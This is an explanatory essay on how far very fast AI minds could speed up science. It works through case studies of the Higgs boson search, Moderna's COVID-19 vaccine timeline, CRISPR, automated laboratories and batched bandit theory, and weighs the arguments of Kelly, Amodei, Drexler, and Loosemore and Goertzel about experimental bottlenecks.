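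By December 2011 both teams had hints of roughly three standard deviations, but physicists require five before they announce a discovery. Going from three to five with no other improvement takes 2.8 times as much data. The teams needed only about twice as much because the beams had more energy in 2012 and the analysis had improved. An analysis method that makes the signal 20% stronger reduces the number of collisions needed by about 30%. Better analysis can therefore shorten the wait, but physicists still need some collisions to analyse.

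### Which of the 48 years could have gone faster

The stages between the prediction and the discovery took roughly this long:

| Stage | Years | What took most of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1964–1971 | 7 | Turning the idea into a theory whose equations give finite answers |
| 1971–1984 | 13 | Building and running earlier machines, which found the W and Z particles |
| 1984–1994 | 10 | Designing the LHC, testing magnets and persuading governments |
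| 1994–2008 | 14 | Construction |
| 2008–2010 | 1½ | Repairs after an accident, and restarting |
| 2010–2012 | 2¼ | Collecting and analysing collisions |

Kilo-ems could have done the first seven years of theory in about two and a half days. They would have gained less in the next two stages, because physicists needed separate colliders to produce the W and Z particles, and engineers had to build prototype magnets to see whether they worked. CERN's member states were also slow. They approved the LHC in December 1994 but could afford only a version missing a third of its main magnets until other countries contributed enough for a complete machine.

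Assume that fast thought had removed all 30 years before approval, which is too generous. Construction, repairs and collisions would still have taken almost 18 years, so the whole project would have gone at most 2.7 times faster. A kilo-em would have waited nearly 18,000 subjective years for the result.

Faster industry would have helped more. The collider has 1,232 main bending magnets, each about 15 metres long and weighing 35 tonnes, and factories took years to make them. More production lines could have finished the work much sooner, but CERN paid for most of it from a fairly steady annual budget and couldn't afford to hurry. The old collider also occupied the tunnel until 2000. If industry had worked ten times faster, and somebody had paid for it, construction and repairs would have taken about a year and a half, and collecting data would have been the longest stage.

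Some of the building work is hard to speed up at any price. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its intended strength, which is 77 subjective years for a kilo-em. The magnets work at −271°C, and engineers need weeks to cool each eighth of the ring evenly. Builders also found a Roman villa where one of the detectors was to go, and archaeologists needed about six months to excavate it.

The 2008 accident at the Large Hadron Collider is the best candidate for a delay that more thought might have prevented. Nine days after the first beam circulated that September, a faulty electrical joint between two magnets melted, and tonnes of helium escaped into the tunnel. CERN had to remove 53 magnets, and the beams didn't return for 14 months. Engineers already knew how to measure the resistance of a joint. A fast mind with a few subjective centuries to think about each part of the machine might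 well have insisted on measuring every joint.

The final two years depended on how many collisions the machine could produce. CERN is upgrading the LHC to run with much more intense beams, which should deliver as many collisions in a few weeks as the teams had collected by July 2012. This is like running many experiments at once, and it helps fast minds as much as slow ones. But the upgrade has taken more than a decade of further design and construction.

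### The next collider

CERN plans to shut down the LHC from mid-2026 until about 2030 for this upgrade. After that, CERN hopes to build the Future Circular Collider in a new tunnel 91 kilometres around. CERN's 2025 feasibility study put the cost of the tunnel and the first machine at about 15 billion Swiss francs. The member states expect to decide whether to build it around 2028. Digging could start in the early 2030s, and the first machine, which would collide electrons with their antiparticles to study the Higgs boson in detail, would begin work in the second half of the 2040s. A proton collider with roughly six times the energy of the LHC would follow in the same tunnel in the 2070s.

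A kilo-em would have to wait about 20,000 subjective years from now to see the first collisions, and more than 40,000 to see protons collide. The writer Kevin Kelly and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have used colliders as an example of how little extra intelligence can do without new data. The example is fair if a fast mind only wants to interpret results, but the mind could also spend the wait trying to design a smaller collider. In 2019 physicists at Berkeley used a laser and a tube of plasma to accelerate electrons to 7.8 GeV in 20 centimetres. The long accelerator at Stanford would need about half a kilometre to do the same. Nobody yet knows how to join many of these plasma stages and get beams good enough for a collider. Even a very fast designer would have to build prototypes to find out, but each would fit in a laboratory.

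## A vaccine designed in two days: experiments on cells and patients

Most biological experiments fit in an ordinary laboratory, unlike many in particle physics, but using smaller equipment doesn't make cells grow faster. Human cells in culture typically divide about once a day, or every 2.7 subjective years for a kilo-em, and a patient may need months to recover from an illness. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is a good test of how much these waits matter, because its designers finished in two days and official sources give dates for the steps that followed.

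The vaccine contains messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, in this case the spike protein that the coronavirus uses to enter human cells. Tiny particles of fat carry the RNA into a person's cells, which make the spike, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Once researchers know which protein they want, designing the vaccine mostly means writing out a sequence of genetic letters, which a fast mind could do at full speed.

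### Two days out of 342

According to Moderna (2020), the Chinese authorities shared the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and scientists at the company and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settled the vaccine's sequence on 13 January. The first volunteer received an injection on 16 March. Mezher (2020) reports in *FDA issues EUA for Moderna COVID vaccine* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December, a day after its advisers voted 20–0 in favour with one abstention.

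| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days | Subjective years for a kilo-em |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11–13 January | 2 | 5.5 |
| Making the first batch | 13 January – 7 February | 25 | 68 |
| Testing the batch and shipping it | 7–24 February | 17 | 47 |
| Preparing to inject the first volunteer | 24 February – 16 March | 21 | 57 |
| Small trials, and preparing the large one | 16 March – 27 July | 133 | 364 |
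| Large trial, up to the application | 27 July – 30 November | 126 | 345 |
| FDA review | 30 November – 18 December | 18 | 49 |
| Total | | 342 | 936 |

If the design had taken no time, the vaccine would have arrived two days earlier, cutting the total time by 0.6%. A kilo-em that began work when the sequence came out would have waited more than 900 subjective years for permission to use the vaccine.

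People also had to think during the later steps, so fast minds could have saved somewhat more than two days. The US Government Accountability Office audited the government's programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. In its report, *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), officials from one unnamed company say they would normally take six months to review the data from a medium-sized trial before starting a large one, but took three weeks in the pandemic. A kilo-em could do three weeks of analysis in half an hour. If Moderna also needed three weeks, and fast minds had done that review, the FDA's review and the design instantly, the project would have taken 301 days instead of 342, a saving of 12%.

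The two days of design also relied on years of earlier experiments. NIH (2020) credits the quick start to research on SARS and MERS, two diseases caused by related viruses. The scientists were already working on a MERS vaccine that targeted the spike, and they knew from work on earlier coronaviruses how to change two of its building blocks to keep it in the right shape. A fast mind with only the new sequence would have needed laboratory work before it could write a good design.

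### Which delays came from biology

Volunteers in the large trial received two doses 28 days apart. According to *From Bench to the Clinic*, the researchers counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second dose, to give the immune system time to respond. So no illness could count toward the main result in the first 42 days, or 115 subjective years.

The researchers then had to wait for people to fall ill. They had given about half of the 30,420 volunteers salt water instead of the vaccine, and all of them went on with their ordinary lives. The FDA based its decision on 11 cases among 14,134 vaccinated people and 185 among 14,073 who received salt water:

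**efficacy = 1 − (11 / 14,134) / (185 / 14,073) = 94.1%**

Doubling the number of volunteers would have roughly halved the time to collect a given number of cases. A worsening epidemic also shortened the wait. Moderna reported 95 cases on 16 November and 196 two weeks later.

A very good vaccine needs far fewer cases than a mediocre one. If the two groups are the same size and the vaccine has efficacy e, then:

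**share of cases in the vaccinated group = (1 − e) / (2 − e)**

In a trial with equal groups, about 50% of cases occur among vaccinated people if the vaccine is useless, and about 6% if its efficacy is 94%. About ten cases are usually enough to tell these apart. If the vaccine prevents 30% of cases, the share is 41%, and it takes about 250 cases to distinguish the vaccine reliably from a useless one. Moderna's trial therefore produced many more cases than were needed to show that the vaccine had some effect, although the extra cases made the estimate of efficacy more precise.

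Side effects took longer to check. The FDA required half of the volunteers to be observed for at least two months after their second dose. Even if everyone had received a first dose on the trial's opening day, this would have taken 89 days. Moderna applied after 126 days, so an unlimited supply of volunteers could have saved at most 37 days.

This rule had a biological basis, since most harmful reactions to vaccines appear within about six weeks, according to GAO. The first small trial also paused for safety. After four volunteers received the lowest dose and four the middle dose, researchers checked their health before injecting the rest of those groups, and checked again before giving anyone the highest dose.

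Other delays were mainly financial. Companies normally run trials one after another, partly so that they don't have to pay for the very expensive later trials if an early one fails. In 2020 the US government committed about $13 billion to vaccines, and companies overlapped their trials and began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked. They also ran some animal studies alongside human ones. On 5 August, more than a week after the large human trial had begun, NIH announced that the vaccine protected mice.

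According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer. For COVID-19, people thinking at ordinary speed cut this to about a year, mostly by spending more and waiting less between steps.

Manufacturing was harder to speed up. Staff at one vaccine plant told GAO that they waited four to twelve weeks for supplies that normally shipped within a week. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they had promised the government by the end of March. Fast minds could have planned the factories better, but people would still have had to build them and fill the vials.

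Suppose that rules, lack of money and thinking had caused no delay. Making a batch would still have taken 25 days and testing it 17, and a single trial with 28 days between doses and six weeks of observation would have brought the total to about 112 days. That is a third of the actual time, but still more than 300 subjective years for a kilo-em. This schedule would also have meant giving thousands of people a dose that nobody had tried on a human. A fast mind that wanted vaccines sooner would have gained more from changes to how people ran the trials than from a faster design, but some of those changes would have put volunteers in greater danger.

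### Ordinary drugs and old mice

Most new medicines go through the same three phases of human trials at a more leisurely pace. The usual lengths below come from the FDA's general guide to drug development:

| Phase | Main purpose | Usual length | Time before Moderna's next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test safety and doses in fewer than 100 people | Several months | 2½ months |
| 2 | Look for benefits and common side effects in dozens to hundreds | Several months to 2 years | 2 months |
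| 3 | Measure benefits and harms in hundreds to thousands | 1 to 4 years | 4 months |

Fast minds could also help by reducing the number of failed trials. Roughly nine out of ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If a company tests one drug at a time and each has a one-in-ten chance of success, it will need ten attempts on average. If better analysis raised the chance to one in two, it would need an average of only two, though each trial would take as long as before.

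Research on ageing is slower still. Laboratory mice commonly live for two to three years, so testing whether a drug extends their lives takes about that long. The best-known result came from the US Interventions Testing Program, which tests drugs at three separate laboratories. The researchers planned to start giving mice rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, when the mice were young, but finding a way to put it into food took so long that the mice were 600 days old when treatment began. Even so, the programme reported in 2009 that the drug extended their lives. The age by which 90% of the mice had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males.

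A kilo-em would have lived 1,600 subjective years before those mice got their first dose. Using more mice would have made the result more precise, but it wouldn't have made them age faster. If the best dose for the next study depends on the result of the last one, each attempt takes another two or three years. Human ageing takes decades, so researchers would like a biomarker, a measurement such as a blood test that shows within months whether a treatment is slowing ageing.

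Heart medicine shows the risk of this shortcut. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict a higher risk of death, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The drugs did suppress them, but in 1989 a large American trial found that patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo. A fast mind could look for markers of ageing in decades-old blood samples from people who have since died, just as Einstein used old observations of Mercury. But those samples can't show what a new drug does, so somebody still has to check whether people who take it live longer.

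### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

In late 2008, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, based a general argument on difficulties like these. His essay *Thinkism* describes a popular scenario in which a superhuman AI works out how proteins fold within hours and emails orders to several laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, much as the aliens' chemicals do in Yudkowsky's story. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief behind this scenario, that intelligence alone can solve such problems.

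Kelly writes that without experiments, prototypes and failures, "an intelligence can have thoughts but not results". His main examples are cancer and long life. He argues that nobody has enough data to solve either problem, and that more thinking won't supply it. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism to shorten them. A simulated cell can run much faster, but, as with the simulated liver, somebody has to test it against the real thing, at the real thing's speed.

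The protein example has since supported the other side more than Kelly might have expected. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted many protein structures with about the accuracy of laboratory measurements. But it could predict new structures quickly because biologists had already spent half a century measuring the roughly 170,000 structures it learned from.

Kelly also says that no intelligence could work out how the body functions just by reading scientific papers. He is probably right about the whole body, but reading can achieve more than he suggests. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers described how fish oil changes the blood. Others, which did not cite them, described blood problems that those changes might ease in people with Raynaud's, a condition that makes fingers cold and painful. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment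 without doing an experiment. The evidence that it helped some patients came from a small trial published in 1989.

Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would accelerate science, but concludes that it would not do so instantly. His argument doesn't support his much stronger claim that readers needn't worry about a technological Singularity in their lifetimes. Forty years is long enough for about 2,000 week-long experiments in a row, but only about 15 mouse lifespans, so whether a project could finish within a lifetime depends on how long its experiments take.

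### What "Think Twice" answers

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, argues that people often miss discoveries they already have the materials to make. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but nobody is known to have flown one until 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but people first saw cells with them in the seventeenth century. Around 100 BC, Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a bronze model of the heavens with about 30 gears, and nobody built anything as complicated for more than 1,400 years.

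These examples make it likely that today's scientists are overlooking things too. They are less useful for estimating how many, because a missed invention is much easier to recognise once somebody has made it. A further example is unreliable because the essay dates Indian knowledge of smallpox inoculation both to the eighth century and to 750 BC, then uses the earlier date to claim a 2,550-year delay before vaccination.

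*Think Twice* also argues that intelligent minds need surprisingly little data. In one study, half of the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. But they already knew what Napoleon looked like. Picking one face out of 10,000 familiar ones takes only about 13 bits with ideal encoding, whereas describing a new face takes far more. A doctor might likewise use 168 bits to identify which of several known diseases a patient has, but would learn little from them about how an unknown disease works.

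The essay's most practical suggestions are to run experiments faster, make them more efficient, run more at once and choose better ones. It mentions robots that test 1,536 chemicals at a time, and the possibility of warehouses full of them. A better mind might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. This would help a lot if each experiment took a day, but if each one lasted until a mouse died of old age, ten in sequence would still take more than 20 years.

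The essay has a better answer on simulation. Researchers must check a simulation against the real world, but they can reuse the parts they have checked as often as they like, just as engineers now design bridges from known laws instead of by trial and error. A kilo-em could then run thousands of simulated experiments for every real test. A reader of Kelly's essay made a similar point about digital twins, which are detailed computer models of particular physical systems. But it is hard to know when a question goes beyond what anyone has checked. This is a bigger problem for drugs than for bridges, because a new drug may affect a protein that the simulation left out.

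*Think Twice* suggests that biologists might also build chemical networks that imitate cells but work faster. These networks would have to pass the same kind of test. It also proposes that doctors could treat ageing by repairing damage as it accumulates, without understanding everything about the cell. That could make the research much simpler, though a repair that seems to work in the first year might still cause cancer in the tenth.

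### A century of biology in five to ten years

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, accepts most of Kelly's premises but makes a far more optimistic forecast. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than humans. They would control laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run. He lists five factors that would limit them.

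The speed of the outside world is one limit, since cells, animals, machines and people take time to respond. A shortage of data is another. Physicists, for example, have more theories than their colliders can test. Some systems are also too complex or chaotic for any forecaster, however intelligent, to predict much further ahead. Human constraints include laws, habits and the requirements for clinical trials. Physical laws also set limits that nobody can change, such as the speed of light.

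Amodei expects these factors to slow AI heavily at first, and AI to find ways around many of them later. It might develop cell experiments that replace animal studies, build instruments to collect missing data, or help governments improve the trial system. Physical laws and some of the other limits would remain. He guesses that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

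He is very sceptical that they could make 100 years of progress in one year, but open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. Although both would be at least a hundredfold acceleration, these views are consistent if each round of experiments has a minimum length but researchers can run any number side by side. A study that follows mice for two and a half years can't finish within one year. In ten years, researchers could run four such studies in sequence, with thousands of others at the same time.

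To support the forecast, Amodei argues that perhaps more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or change living things. Examples include better microscopes, cheap genome sequencing and CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. Amodei thinks AI systems that are talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times more often, because a small number of people make most of them, often on modest budgets, and many don't depend on one another.

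The claim about tools doesn't settle how much faster overall progress would be. Suppose new tools account for half of progress, and AI produces them ten times faster. If the other half continues alongside at its old pace, total progress is 5.5 times faster. But if every new treatment needs a new tool, followed by testing that takes as long as developing the tool used to, the whole process is 1.8 times faster, because the testing doesn't speed up. Amodei gets a tenfold speedup overall by assuming that most other progress in biology and medicine follows from the tools.

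### CRISPR as a test case

Amodei's best example of a late discovery is CRISPR. He writes that scientists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The full history supports him less than his summary does. In 1987 Japanese researchers found strange repeated DNA in a bacterium and did not know what it was for. In 2005 several groups noticed that the pieces between the repeats matched viral DNA, which they could see only because other scientists had sequenced enough viruses. An experiment in 2007 confirmed that bacteria used the system for defence. In 2012 researchers showed they could program it to cut any DNA they chose.

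For much of the 25 years, researchers lacked data as well as ideas. A fast mind might have saved most of the last five years, and perhaps some of the earlier ones by asking for the right genomes. Messenger RNA vaccines are a better example of Amodei's point, since the scientists who made them possible struggled for years to get funding and attention.

CRISPR also shows how long it can take to turn a tool into a treatment. British regulators approved the first CRISPR medicine, for sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder, in November 2023, eleven years after the key experiment. Discovering the tool ten years earlier would probably have brought the medicine forward by about ten years, so Amodei is right that early discoveries are valuable. But at that pace, a tool that AI discovered at the start of his five to ten years would not produce its first medicine until after that period had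 ended.

Amodei expects trials to become much quicker. He argues that many are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. The calculation with ten cases and 250 supports this. He thinks an effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year, and that regulators should arguably have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in two months instead of nine. If those two months had started at the first injection, researchers would have had 33 days after the second dose to look for side effects, out of the 42 days in which most appear.

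Of the 31 sickle-cell patients whom the FDA could assess after the treatment, 29 went at least a year without a severe attack. Because the effect was so large, 31 patients were enough. But the first American patient received the treatment in 2019, more than four years before approval. Doctors had to collect each patient's cells, edit them, put them back, and watch for at least a year to see whether the attacks had stopped. A large effect reduces the number of patients a trial needs much more than it reduces the time each patient must spend in it.

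The forecast therefore seems most believable for infections and other conditions where patients respond within weeks, and least believable for ageing. Amodei predicts that the human lifespan could double, but adds in a footnote that people might not know within the forecast's five to ten years whether it had. He hopes reliable biomarkers will allow quicker trials, but researchers would have to validate those too.

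### An unknown enzyme and a drug for scarred lungs

Amodei's company has since tried to find new tools of this kind. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 of its Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. If all the agents worked the whole time, they did a total of 2.3 years of searching, about as much as one kilo-em would do in the same 21 hours. They could work quickly because other people had already collected and sequenced the DNA.

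In early October, according to CNN, nobody yet knew what the system did. To find out, biologists would typically put the genes into living cells, grow the cells and see what changed, as they did with CRISPR in 2007. The system might be a valuable editing tool or have no practical use. There is also a dispute over credit. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result essentially matched unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, though he did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic said it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

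AI-designed drugs have got further, and they show a similar contrast between searching and testing. One of the most advanced is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The company says it took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to having a compound ready for further testing. It announced the compound in early 2021.

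In June 2025, *Nature Medicine* published the results of a phase 2a trial, an early test of whether the drug helps patients. The trial had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks, or 230 subjective years for a kilo-em. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. That is encouraging, but each dose group had fewer than 20 people, so the drug needed larger and longer trials. The main trials of earlier drugs for the disease followed each patient for a year, because untreated lungs get worse so gradually that a shorter trial could easily miss a drug's effect.

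## Automated laboratories and training runs: getting more from each round of experiments

In its trial, Insilico gave different doses of rentosertib to different patients during the same 12 weeks. Testing one dose after another would have taken several times as long. Running more experiments at once is one way to learn more in the time spent waiting for results. Researchers can also make their experiments smaller and quicker, or choose them better.

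### A million doses

Suppose a microbiologist wants to find the lowest dose of an antibiotic that kills a certain bacterium, out of a million possible doses. Each test takes a week. The highest dose certainly works, and if one dose works, every higher dose does too. With one test per round, the best method is to test the middle dose, discard the half that can't contain the lowest effective dose, and repeat, which takes 20 rounds.

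With 99 tests per round, the microbiologist can try dose number 10,000, number 20,000 and so on up to 990,000. The results show which block of 10,000 doses contains the threshold. A second round narrows this to 100 doses, and a third to one. In general, w tests divide the remaining doses into w + 1 blocks, so for N possible doses:

**rounds = log N / log (w + 1), rounded up**

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | A kilo-em's wait, in subjective years |
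|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 383 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 | 115 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 | 57 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 | 38 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 | 19 |

Going from 20 rounds to three takes about 15 times as many tests, and going from three to one multiplies that number by more than 3,000. Running every possible follow-up at once looked like far too many tests for Hanson's researchers, but a laboratory that accepts a few rounds can avoid most of them. Adding tests to each round soon brings little benefit, though, because halving the number of rounds requires roughly squaring the number of tests in each one.

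### What a few large batches can do

Trials of medical treatments rarely give such clear answers, because some patients recover on a bad treatment and others die on a good one. Statisticians study this difficulty as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. Each option has an unknown average payoff, and each try gives a random payoff around that average. The aim is to find the best option without wasting too many tries on the others. Regret is the total payoff lost compared with always choosing the best option.

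If somebody can learn from each try before making the next, the best methods have a worst-case regret that grows with the square root of T, the number of tries. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, asked how much worse this gets when results arrive only in batches, as they do in clinical trials. In their method, doctors give each of two treatments to half of the patients in a batch. If one treatment is clearly better, all later patients get it. If not, the doctors run another, larger batch. In the last batch, everyone gets whichever treatment has done better so far. With M batches, the worst-case regret grows roughly as:

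**regret ≈ Tᵃ, where a = 1 / (2 − 2¹⁻ᴹ)**

For a million patients, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, this gives:

| Batches | a | Approximate regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 1,000 |

The method works because the early batches are small. With three batches, the doctors make their first comparison after about 2,700 patients and their second after about 139,000. If one treatment is much worse, the doctors can tell after the first batch, before many people have received that treatment. If the difference is slight, they need the second batch to detect it, but each patient on the worse treatment loses little.

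The number of batches needed to get this close to fully sequential learning grows as log log T, which is about four for a million patients and five for a trillion. Squaring the number of patients adds only one batch. In *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2019) extended the result to any number of options by dropping the clearly worse ones after each batch. They also proved that no method can match this with substantially fewer batches, even if the experimenter chooses each batch's size after seeing earlier results.

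On easier problems, where one option is clearly ahead, matching the best sequential methods takes more batches, roughly log T for T tries, or about 14 for a million. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that once the number of batches reaches some fixed multiple of log T, adding more reduces the regret by at most a constant factor.

These results mean that a fast mind with plenty of apparatus would lose very little by learning in batches. Suppose each patient takes a year to respond. Treating a million patients one at a time would take a million years, but treating them in five batches would take five years. At k = 1,000, the mind would still experience those five years as 5,000, and thinking between batches would not shorten the wait.

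### Keys in locked boxes

The theorems assume someone can list all the options at the start and try any of them in any round. In many projects, such as the plant breeder's, each round has to finish before the options for the next become available.

The Japanese researchers who found the strange repeats now called CRISPR in 1987 could not have planned an experiment that year to program the system to cut DNA, because nobody knew there was a system. Physicists needed results from earlier colliders before they could sensibly design the LHC. In both cases, the next experiment depended on an earlier result for its question or the design of its apparatus, so running more experiments in the first round would not have helped much.

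A fast mind could make more projects fit the theorems by listing more options in advance, though only for results it can imagine. During a week-long experiment, a kilo-em has 19 subjective years to plan for those results, and it might notice that some of the follow-ups could start immediately.

A list of options can also be too long to test in full. If a solution has 20 ingredients and each can have ten concentrations, there are 10²⁰ possible mixtures. Researchers then need a model that uses results from the mixtures they have tested to predict results for the rest. Most automated laboratories work this way.

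### Robots that choose their next experiment

An automated laboratory, often called a self-driving laboratory, combines robots with software that uses each set of results to choose the next experiments. AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and automated experimentation* lists two early examples. The first, Adam, which Ross King and colleagues described in 2009, formed hypotheses about yeast and tested them. In 2020 Benjamin Burger and colleagues in Liverpool built the second, a mobile robot that moved between ordinary laboratory instruments and chose its experiments in batches. It ran 688 experiments in eight days and found catalysts about six times more active than the ones it started with.

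The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, became the best-known example in 2023. It tried to make inorganic materials that computers had predicted would be stable. Software proposed recipes based on published ones, robots mixed and heated the powders, and more software identified the products from X-ray measurements. In 17 days the laboratory tried about 350 recipes, and its developers reported that it had made 41 of its 58 targets. Recipes modelled on the literature produced 35 of these, and learning from failed attempts added only six.

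Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave in London and Leslie Schoop at Princeton, examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had not made any new materials. The predicted materials had different elements arranged in a regular order, but many samples looked like known compounds in which those elements were mixed at random. The Berkeley team defended the laboratory's performance but accepted that a trained person could analyse the measurements better than its software had.

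The robots had sped up mixing and heating so much that interpretation became the weak point. A fast mind would be very useful for that work. If an expert needed a full day to analyse each of the 41 samples properly, a kilo-em could analyse them all in an hour.

More recent laboratories have focused on getting more data from the same equipment. Many pump chemicals through a thin tube, where the chemicals react as they flow. Until recently, the software changed the mixture, waited for the flow to settle, and then took one measurement. AIChE's *Speeding Up “Self-Driving” Labs* quotes Milad Abolhasani, a chemical engineer at North Carolina State University, as saying that a ten-minute reaction meant waiting 20 to 30 minutes for each measurement.

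Abolhasani's group now continuously changes the mixture and measures it. According to Labcompare's *Study: Dynamic Flow Experiments Increase Materials Data 10-fold*, the system records data every half second and, once trained, identified the best candidate materials on its first try. It collects at least ten times more data than earlier techniques, according to NC State's *Researchers Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025).

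A reading every half second would give 3,000 readings in the 25 minutes that a single reading used to take. But neighbouring readings come from almost the same mixture, so, like successive frames of the falling apple, they contain much less information than their number suggests. Faster readings also don't speed up the chemistry, so a kilo-em who wanted to see a mixture after ten minutes of reacting would still wait a subjective week.

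### Thirty-six thousand reactions in six rounds

In the largest of these projects, OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks and used the model to choose experiments aimed at lowering the cost of making protein. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, takes the protein-making machinery out of cells and mixes it with DNA, salts and a source of energy. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, the robots prepared and incubated them, and the results went back to GPT-5. The test protein glows green, so the robots could measure the light to estimate how much protein each mixture had made.

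Research & Development World reports that the system tested 36,000 mixtures over six months and reduced the cost to $422 per gram of protein. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a cost 40% lower than the best earlier method's, with 27% more protein per litre. The higher yield alone would have cut the cost by 21%, so the mixture must also have become about a quarter cheaper per litre.

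OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science, and automated laboratories as a way to remove it. But in this project GPT-5 worked through only six rounds, according to *GPT-5 Reduces Cell-Free Protein Synthesis Costs by 40% in Autonomous Lab Collaboration*. Each round included about 6,000 mixtures on average and took about a month.

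According to the bandit theorems, a few very wide rounds suit a problem like this, where the ingredients are known and only their proportions are in doubt. It is less clear why a round took a month. Cell-free reactions usually finish within hours, so most of the time probably went on preparing materials, scheduling the robots and improving the procedure. For a kilo-em, the project would have meant six waits of about 80 subjective years each, which better organisation could presumably have shortened a lot.

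The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the project's limitations significant. A protein that glows is unusually easy to measure, and a good mixture for one protein may not suit another. The project is strong evidence that AI can use robots to tune a known process, but it provides little evidence about whether the same setup could discover a new one.

### Drexler's laboratory in a coffee mug

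Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, expected the apparatus itself to shrink. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined an AI system the size of a coffee mug that thinks a million times faster than a human. It would use three tons of cooling water a minute and 15 megawatts of electricity, and would do as much design work every ten seconds as an engineer does in a year.

Drexler accepted that experiments would slow this system down, but by less than people might expect. Engineers today need many experiments because ordinary materials are unpredictable. For example, they can't be sure how a new alloy will behave after ten million bends, because tiny cracks weaken it and the details of processing determine where the cracks form. Drexler expected machines called assemblers to build things to exact molecular specifications, so designers could calculate more and test less.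 They would experiment only when it was cheaper or faster than calculating, or when they lacked basic knowledge.

The remaining experiments would also be quick. Assemblers could build cell-sized apparatus within minutes, without anyone ordering parts. Tiny mechanical arms would make a million movements per second, and the system could easily run a million experiments at once.

The speed of the arms fits the rule that a smaller limb swings proportionally faster. To a mind with k = 1,000,000, a million movements per second would feel like one movement per second. Building the apparatus would still feel slow, since five minutes would last about nine and a half subjective years.

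The alloy shows a limit of the argument. A machine that bends a metal bar 20 times a second needs almost six days for ten million bends. One of Drexler's arms could bend a sliver of the metal ten million times in ten seconds. But the sliver might be smaller than the crystal grains and flaws where cracks start in a real bar, so surviving the test would reveal little about the bar. Small apparatus is most useful when the thing under study is also small. It could examine a single cell very closely, but it would not make the cell divide faster.

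Drexler's proposal also depends on a general-purpose assembler, which nobody has built in the forty years since his book came out. A fast mind that wanted one would have to begin with today's larger and slower tools. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, gives a more recent and more confident version of the argument. It says that an AI would have to spend some time on physical tests, but that the delay would probably hinder a superintelligence very little.

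### Would it be a coincidence?

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) reply to researcher Anders Sandberg's list of possible limits on self-improving AI, and try to address the experimental bottleneck without assuming any particular technology. They admit that some experiments may be impossible to divide up, just as nine women can't make a baby in one month, but argue that nobody can tell in advance which ones. For example, an AI that seemed to have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow at its usual speed might find a micro-experiment that gave the same information sooner.

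Loosemore and Goertzel mainly argue that the cost and scarcity of good scientists now strongly limit research, so it would be a surprising coincidence if experiments had also reached the unrelated limit of how fast physics allows them to run. In their view, doubling the number of scientists would surely lead some of them to find faster methods. They add that companies complain that researchers are expensive, but not that nature is too slow.

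This is a good argument that experiments can get faster, as in the continuous-flow laboratory, but a much weaker one that they can get fast enough. Loosemore and Goertzel want to show that AI could go from human level to a thousand times that level. If a project needs three days of thought for every day of waiting, making it a thousand times faster means cutting each four-day cycle to less than six minutes. Even with instant thought, the day of waiting would have to shrink at least 250-fold. Thought can be the main limit on a project today even if its experiments can't be sped up anywhere near that much.

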